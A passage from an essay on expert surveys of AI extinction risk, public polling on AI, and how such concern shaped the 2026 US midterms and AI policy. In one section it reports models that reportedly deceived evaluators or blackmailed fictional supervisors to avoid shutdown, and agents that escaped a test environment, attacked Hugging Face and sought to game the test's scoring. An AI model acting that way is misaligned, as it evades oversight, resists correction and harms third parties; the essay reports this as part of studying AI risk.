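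The argument from expert opinion did worst of all at raising estimates. A commenter noticed that it gave the experts' own figure as about 5%, while participants in the poll had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Suppose that people move a quarter of the way towards whatever figure experts give:

new estimate = old estimate + ¼ × (experts' estimate − old estimate).

Someone who began at 24% would fall to about 19%, and someone who began at 1% would rise to 2%. The climate message raises most people's estimates because almost everyone guesses lower than 97%. A message about AI experts could easily lower concern, because Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found that American voters consider AI risks more likely and more harmful than experts do.

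The two numbers also measure different things. The 97% is the share of scientists who accept a fact, while the 5% is how likely experts think a disaster is. A 5% chance that everyone dies would be an enormous danger, but it can sound reassuring to someone who had feared worse. If most experts wanted governments to make the risk a priority, telling people so might have the opposite effect.

The poll was small and its organisers did not analyse it carefully. They included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and participants rated it the third most compelling. This makes it hard to conclude much from any of the rankings.

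Better experiments have tested related questions. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes how Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for retraining or a universal basic income, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. ScienceBlog adds that a forecast of 2060 caused more worry about the next decade than a forecast of 2026, perhaps because people found the earlier date hard to believe. The forecasts did not claim that experts agreed on a danger, but again worry changed a little and policy views hardly at all.

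Consensus messages can also increase support for AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages indirectly increased support for AI research. They raised perceived consensus, which led to more hope and more favourable beliefs, and these in turn increased support. Both AI companies and people who warn about AI could use this method.

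Campaigners have found extinction a difficult subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They also found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after a much-publicised 2023 statement in which prominent AI researchers and company leaders compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Searches are a crude measure, though, since a headline can convince people without their searching for more.

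A longer discussion may change minds more than a single sentence does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended a moderated conversation at Harvard about the subject. Among those who knew little about it beforehand, 60% became more concerned and nobody became less concerned. But the attendees had chosen to come, and the survey had no comparison group.

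### Politicians are a different audience

Nearly all of this evidence is about the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that relatively few studies have examined political elites' views on AI. In an experiment, Schiff and Schiff sent expert information to state legislators, but they measured the legislators' engagement, not whether the legislators changed their minds.

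Politicians could respond to expert agreement more or less than voters do. They have staff who can check a claim and committees that can question the experts. They also have donors, party leaders and re-election to consider, so a legislator may accept what experts say and still vote the other way.

Expert agreement might also help politicians who are already worried about AI to speak up. Like the students in the smoke-filled room, a minister may keep quiet because she fears looking foolish. If many respected experts made a public statement, she could raise the subject with less embarrassment, even if she learned nothing new from it. Surveys of politicians' beliefs would not detect this effect, because only her behaviour would have changed.

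## Do experts agree that AI risk is serious?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys see at least a small chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable, and most want more research on safety. Their estimates of that chance vary widely. In the latest big survey, a quarter of respondents put it at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. A minister could therefore get very different answers depending on which experts she asks and how she words the question.

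### Two surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023, AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, to take a survey. About 15% of them (2,778 people) took part, making it the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time.

AI Impacts asked about the worst outcomes in two ways. All participants estimated the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. Each also answered one of three versions of a second question, assigned at random. The general version covered the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version covered only cases in which this happened because people could not control AI, and the last covered only the next hundred years.

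In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 38% to 51%, depending on the question, gave at least 10%. The median answer was 5% on every question except the one about humans failing to control AI, where it was 10%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

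| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Participants analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median, general version | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general version | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38–51%, by question | 51%, three versions combined |

The doubling of the median overstates how much more worried researchers became. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. Suppose 52 of 100 people answer 5% and 48 answer 10%, so the median is 5%. If four people then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only 0.2 points. In the real surveys, the mean rose by about two points, which is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed.

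These answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Researchers gave them before the incidents of 2026 and may answer differently now.

### How wording changes the answers

The higher median for the question about control makes little sense as a probability. Losing control of AI is only one way it could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, but AI Impacts assigned them at random. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

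Wording has a bigger effect on forecasts of when AI will surpass people. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, and nobody has fully explained it.

Answers might also depend on whether people are used to thinking about very small probabilities. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

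Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that her participants made this mistake. She points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines also gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than the others'. If the numbers were a slip, further thought would probably have lowered them. Her argument is persuasive about the median, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and Grace says that experts' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable.

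People who repeat the results often change their meaning. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI said that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, and Grace says it is unclear how much of the probability participants meant for literal extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* opens with headlines from January 2024 that made the same mistake with the 5% figure.

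When Cian O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one. This is consistent with the other surveys, since a researcher may think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. In the 2024 survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

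### Who didn't answer?

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and they might differ from those who didn't. The half of participants who gave at least 5% were about 7.5% of those invited. If nearly everyone who didn't reply was unworried, the true median would be far lower.

Grace gives good reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. The strongest reason is that participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are very unlikely to have joined the survey because they were worried about the danger.

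One known bias even made the results look less alarming, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to take part, and those who did gave higher estimates of the danger. But none of these checks can reveal the views of people who ignored the invitation because they thought surveys about the future of AI were silly. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably also underrepresented in 2024, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from.

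People who choose to discuss the danger give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at the Harvard event had a median estimate of about 50% before the discussion began, on a question adapted from the one that gave 5% among researchers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. One compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and another says it is at least 10% and calls that absurdly high. The people who made the series admit that their sample is not representative.

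Some experts refuse to give a number. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group, which a median would leave out, said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

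### Panels of forecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same questions of AI experts, the public, and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events. It can check many of their forecasts later, although nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to act on it.

In spring 2026 the institute asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population. This question is narrower than AI Impacts' in that it excludes a loss of power that kills nobody, but it includes disasters that most people would survive. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr as *Bloomberg*, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt known to its writer. It concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the risk is worryingly high.

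Not all of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect slow progress. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the panel still expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

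The institute asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. An update to *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. The two are different because an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate would still answer 25% if she expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid.

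*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the group answered and then answer again. The 272 experts judged that, if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to the other surveys. The US Commerce Department expected Americans to spend about $100 billion on repairs for the year 2000 problem.

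With practical safety measures, five risks stayed above 10%. They included weapons, cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment. The last three could cause losses that large even if people kept control of AI.

### What could an official panel agree on?

The closest thing to an official scientific judgement is the international report on AI safety that Bengio chairs, with support from many governments. Its *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) records agreement on much about current AI. General-purpose AI was already causing harm through deepfakes, scams and biased outputs. Researchers could not explain in understandable terms how these systems reach their outputs, and no existing method could quantitatively guarantee safety.

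The contributors agreed much less about the future, which they called "remarkably uncertain". They said they still disagreed on questions "minor and major" about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and what would reduce the danger. Their agreement that nobody knew how to prove an advanced system safe therefore did not mean they all thought it would be dangerous.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a synthesis of research for which its chair takes final responsibility. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the individual contributors or the governments behind it. Backing the report did not commit a government to its findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later.

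### The case for concern

The most basic reason for concern is that AI systems are becoming more capable and people are giving them control of more tasks, which increases the harm a system with a mistaken goal can do. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) notes that AI systems have solved decades-old mathematical problems and helped scientists design new viruses. Companies use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to send emails and negotiate with suppliers.

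Researchers have also seen behaviour like what Bengio fears. According to TVW, some models in controlled simulations reportedly tried to deceive their evaluators or to blackmail fictional supervisors who were going to shut them down. These results show that current systems can behave this way, but researchers design some of these scenarios to provoke such behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

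A real incident is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by two outside research groups, summarised by SMARTmania, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening.

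The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could game it. This fits the older worry that a machine could do serious harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, though it isn't evidence that the agents sought power over people. The incident also suggests that a leading company could not reliably contain its own systems.

Some researchers fear that AI will start to improve itself, with each version helping to build a better one faster than people can check it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) discusses this possibility. Researchers disagree about when AI will be able to do this. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, described in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said that AI could already improve itself in this way, 21% expected it within two years and 35% thought it would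 take between three and 25 years. The poll is too small to be conclusive, but 64% of respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that such a system would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

### The case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a detailed sceptical view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to rebuild their work around a new technology. They reject the idea that a more intelligent system will automatically gain power over people. In their view, companies can control AI by restricting its access, monitoring it and building in fail-safes, as they do with other dangerous technology. They consider a catastrophe caused by a system's own goals speculative, and prefer policies that help society withstand many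 kinds of harm.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but it is less reassuring about systems that companies run inside their own laboratories, because companies can use those before any customer adopts them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better ordinary security might have stopped the agents, in which case the incident is a reason to improve security and not to expect extinction.

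Other sceptics complain that the predictions are too vague to test. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims need to be falsifiable. Her criticism applies well to a statement that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, but less well to the steps that might lead there. Researchers can test whether systems deceive their evaluators or resist shutdown, and a series of capable systems that never did either would be evidence against the predictions.

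Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily cause a deadly pandemic. He argues that designing a virus is only the beginning, because making it requires the right steps in the right order under the right conditions, and most attempts would fail. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the work. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggests it could use an automated laboratory. Both answers assume a system much more capable than today's, so people who doubt that companies will build one soon have little reason to accept them.

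LeCun also thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, but TVW quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate all the information people receive. Someone who shares his view might oppose strict safety rules because they could favour the largest companies over smaller competitors.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Severin Field tested whether experts disagree partly because some of them have never encountered the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the central step in Bengio's argument, which is the idea that systems with very different goals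 tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

Field suggests that this lack of knowledge influences how people judge the risk. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their concern could explain why they know more about it. The AI Impacts result also counts against a simple version of his explanation, since researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else. And some well-known sceptics, including LeCun, have argued about these ideas in public for years.

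His results suggest that being skilled at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its dangers. A government that surveys machine-learning researchers learns what people close to the technology think, but many of them may be giving their first impressions.

### Agreement on priority without agreement on probability

Field also found that 78% of his participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Larger surveys also found support for more work on safety. In 2016, 47% of machine-learning researchers wanted their field to give safety a higher priority, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% in a similar survey. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more safety research.

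This agreement is real, but it covers many different concerns. The 2021 paper defined AI safety to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, which a researcher could support just to stop a medical program from making mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* was more specific, since its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But it gave no probability, so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 50% could both sign it.

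Experts are not close to a consensus on probability. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania points to the wide spread in the 2024 survey and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". He is right about the numbers, but people can disagree about a probability and still agree about what to do.

Suppose a research programme would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth. With 8.3 billion people alive, someone who puts that chance at 1% would expect the programme to save 8.3 million lives on average, and someone who puts it at 25% would expect about 208 million. Both should want to fund it. They may disagree about a measure with major drawbacks, such as slowing AI development for years and delaying the medical advances it might bring.

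In 2024, 72% of researchers surveyed wanted more safety research. When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said faster, 29% said the current pace and 34% said slower. Governments therefore have fairly strong expert support for studying the danger, but experts don't agree on whether to slow AI development.

A low estimate can also depend on governments acting, as one of Hanania's readers noticed. Imagine an expert who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% without regulation and 1% with it, and who is 95% sure that governments will regulate. Her overall estimate is

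0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%.

If officials took her 2% as a reason not to regulate, the risk by her own reckoning would be 20%.

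## Does public concern lead to policy?

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, but most Americans think it needs more regulation. In the hopeful argument, elites act without pressure from voters. If they don't, voters may be able to push them, but how well this works depends largely on how salient AI is to voters.

### How often governments follow opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which Americans' views on a policy had clearly shifted. A year later, the policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%, and in most of the others it had not changed. When policy did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy and opinion matched more often when the shift in opinion was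 large or the issue was salient.

Policy would have matched opinion half the time by chance, so two-thirds is a modest success. Some of the matches may also have occurred because politicians led opinion, or because an event such as a war changed both opinion and policy. Page and Shapiro looked at whether opinion or policy changed first and concluded that opinion was often a cause of the policy change.

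Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed 30 studies. Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers tested, and the effect was larger on issues that mattered more to the public. Burstein later argued that such estimates are too high because pollsters mostly ask about issues people already care about, so researchers rarely study the many issues that Congress decides without any polling on them.

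In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each one within four years. They compared the views of middle-income people with those of people richer than 90% of Americans, and with the positions of powerful interest groups. Once they accounted for the rich and the interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

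Other political scientists reanalysed the data and disagreed. Peter Enns pointed out that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things, so the middle usually gets what it wants even if politicians listen only to the rich. Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that Gilens and Page's method could miss ordinary citizens' influence even if it was large. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the middle and the rich took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

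The critics are probably right that the study doesn't show that ordinary people are powerless. But their objections don't apply to the 43% figure, which suggests that a large majority in favour of regulating AI could easily wait years for a law. The rich people in this research are also a different group from the elites who decide AI policy. A dentist, for example, may be richer than 90% of Americans but have no special influence over AI policy.

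### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that companies usually get the rules they want when few voters care about the issue, a pattern he calls "quiet politics". He studied fights over the rules for company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, where managers usually got their way. Politicians gain little by mastering technical questions that don't affect how people vote, so they rely on companies for expertise, and journalists often do the same. Once many voters care about an issue, politicians can win votes by opposing the companies, and the companies' expertise gives them less influence.

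If he is right, AI companies should have had the most influence while the public ignored AI, and they should lose some as it becomes an election issue. They may still influence the details of policy, because few voters will follow those decisions and the companies will send their best engineers to the meetings. If voters demand a law on dangerous AI and get one, for example, officials must still decide which systems need testing, what counts as a failed test and who may inspect the results.

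### Belief stayed level while salience rose

Polls on AI show that belief in a risk and its salience can change separately. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of American voters said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk. That was about the same share as in August 2025, even though AI agents had since broken into a company's systems and prominent researchers had warned of extinction.

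Over much of the same period, many more Americans came to want politicians to focus on AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports the share of Americans who pick AI as one of the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. That share was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October.

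Growing dislike of AI can't explain the last of those increases. Navigator Research also found in *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) that the share with an unfavourable view of AI fell from 51% to 45% between September and October, even as people gave AI a higher priority.

People became more pessimistic about AI's everyday harms, though their belief in the worst outcome hardly changed. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). The share expecting fewer jobs rose 14 points to 70%.

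In 2023, most Americans apparently believed that AI might end humanity but thought Congress had more pressing things to do. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a July YouGov poll in which about three in four Democrats and Republicans alike thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The think tank behind the poll favours caution about AI, so its choice of questions may have raised that figure. Three months later, regulating AI came 11th among 15 priorities in a different poll, reported in Axios' *Poll* (2023), below avoiding a government shutdown and reforming health care.

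AI is still some way down the list of Americans' concerns. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that 61% picked inflation and the cost of living, nearly three times as many as picked AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues that January, though it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

AI looks more important when polls let people rate each issue separately than when they make people choose between issues. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. But the percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. Polls that make voters choose are more useful to a politician deciding which issues to campaign on.

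Some of AI's rise in Navigator Research's polls may reflect dissatisfaction with how governments handle it, since questions like these don't separate dissatisfaction from how important people consider the issue. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress.

### What people are afraid of

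"AI" on a list of priorities covers many different fears. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that asked Americans about several of these fears.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Share calling it a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
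| People lose the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

A third of the country sees a high risk of extinction, which is remarkable, but about twice as many people see a high risk to jobs. The parties also differ more on extinction than on some other subjects. Extinction worried 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans, while majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking and job losses.

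Poll results on extinction risk depend heavily on the wording. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* cites a Politico poll in which 63% saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would wipe out humanity, while 33% called the risk high. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can consistently say that AI "could" destroy humanity and that the risk isn't "high". A campaigner who quotes the 63% and a sceptic who quotes the 33% may therefore be describing the same voters.

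People care about control of AI when a pollster raises it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said it about promoting innovation. Most people in both parties rated the first two goals that highly.

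The public agrees much less on who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of voters, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. When Navigator Research let people pick three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. A legislator who does nothing about AI can therefore cite this disagreement as a reason.

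Many voters also have no preferred party on AI. In Navigator Research's October poll, 44% either trusted neither party on the issue or weren't sure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy. That leaves room for politicians of either party to take up AI, but it also makes it harder for worried voters to punish anyone for neglecting it.

Comparable evidence from other countries is thinner and older. A 2023 study by the accounting firm KPMG found that 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation necessary. The share confident that government could regulate it ranged from 45% in Britain to 86% in China, with Japan at 47% and India at 70%. People outside the United States also want AI regulated, but the study doesn't show whether they would change their vote over AI.

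### The November 2026 elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first national test of whether public concern about AI would lead to policy. Democrats won control of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an exit poll for NBC in which 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. Because these questions tie AI to data centres, a voter furious about her electricity bill and a voter afraid of extinction could give the same answer, and the totals don't show how many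 there were of each.

CBS News also found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, because the issue did not matter enough to them to change their vote.

Voters could act on this opinion more easily through ballot measures, because a Republican could vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by a group of survey researchers, counts 41 measures to restrict data centres and reports that voters approved 40. The measures ranged from a 180-day pause in Maine to a ban in Ohio.

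### What did the AI money buy?

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic donated to it on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

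NDTV Profit gives the results shortly after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Leading the Future's higher success rate says little about its influence, since many of its candidates were in safe seats. Suppose that 40 of them had a 95% chance of winning without any help and the other eight had a 40% chance. The expected number of winners is then

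40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.40 = 41.2,

which is almost exactly how many won. These odds are invented, but they show that the network could have had this record without changing a single result.

Leading the Future did worse in the contested races. It spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost a state that Republicans normally win. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", but adds that in the closest races most Republicans lost whichever AI network had supported them. Her loss may therefore reflect a general turn against Republicans rather than voters punishing her for taking the industry's money.

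Voters had reasons besides data centres to vote for Democrats. Less than four weeks before the election, AP's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* described a poll in which about eight in ten voters named the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, and about two-thirds named the war in Iran. About half wanted Democrats to control Congress, while roughly four in ten wanted Republicans to. A swing toward Democrats helps those who never mentioned data centres as well as those who campaigned against them.

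Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 Americans in August 2026 about data centres and how they planned to vote. Opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. This is better evidence than a list of election winners, but both answers came from one survey, so it can't show which attitude came first. President Trump praised data centres loudly all year, and some people who had already decided to vote against his party may have turned against data centres because he liked them. A stronger test would compare districts where the Democrat made data centres an issue with similar districts where the Democrat did not.

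The most expensive AI contest is also hard to interpret. In June, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him, and Public First about $15 million for him. The industry could present his loss as a warning to other candidates. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters hadn't rejected it. And according to NDTV Profit, the race mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

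Leading the Future's later caution fits Culpepper's theory. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that by late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Supporting safe candidates can still help the groups, because those candidates will be in Congress anyway and may remember who supported them. Some candidates may not return the favour, though. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida after backing state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

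### From data centres to catastrophic risk

Public anger has already produced policy on data centres. Texas welcomed them in 2025, but in 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said the state would stop issuing new permits, despite Trump's support for building more. New York also paused permits for large ones. Abbott still lost the election, but his change of course suggests that politicians respond quickly to a prominent local issue, even when that means opposing their party's leader.

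The same anger may not produce policy on AI risk. When researchers in Talking Points Memo asked people why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% the cost of utilities and 13% a broad distrust of AI and the industry. A government could satisfy many of them without making AI any easier to control, by moving the data centre, limiting its noise and making the company pay for its own electricity.

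The timing also suggests that fear of AI was not the main cause. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, opposition to local data centres rose 12 points to 61% between early spring and early summer of 2026, while Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable. If growing fear of AI had driven the increase, those views should have become more negative.

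Governments could also address concern about jobs without making AI safer. In the October poll by Reuters and Ipsos, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. The obvious remedies are retraining, income support and a tax on companies that replace people with machines, but a country could adopt all three while its AI companies built a system that nobody could control. Concern about hacking is more relevant to that danger, because a test of whether an AI system can break into computers is useful both to banks and to people worried about an AI escaping its makers.

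Unrelated anger can still help. A shortage of data centres could slow the training of more capable systems, whatever voters' reasons for opposing the centres, though companies might build in other states or countries. Anger at the industry also makes legislators less afraid of its opposition to a safety law. And some of the new members of Congress have plans ready, which Kingdon thought essential when a policy window opens. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won seats with Public First's help.

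They will find it easier to introduce a bill than to pass one. A federal law needs both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. An opponent has to win only once along the way. If a safety bill had an 80% chance in the House, a 40% chance in the Senate after that and a 50% chance of the president's signature, its overall chance would be

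0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16.

Voters could raise each of those odds by caring more about AI. But a senator who wants to show she has listened can also vote for a bill on electricity prices, which more of her constituents asked for and fewer AI companies have reason to oppose.

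## How have elites responded to AI risk so far?

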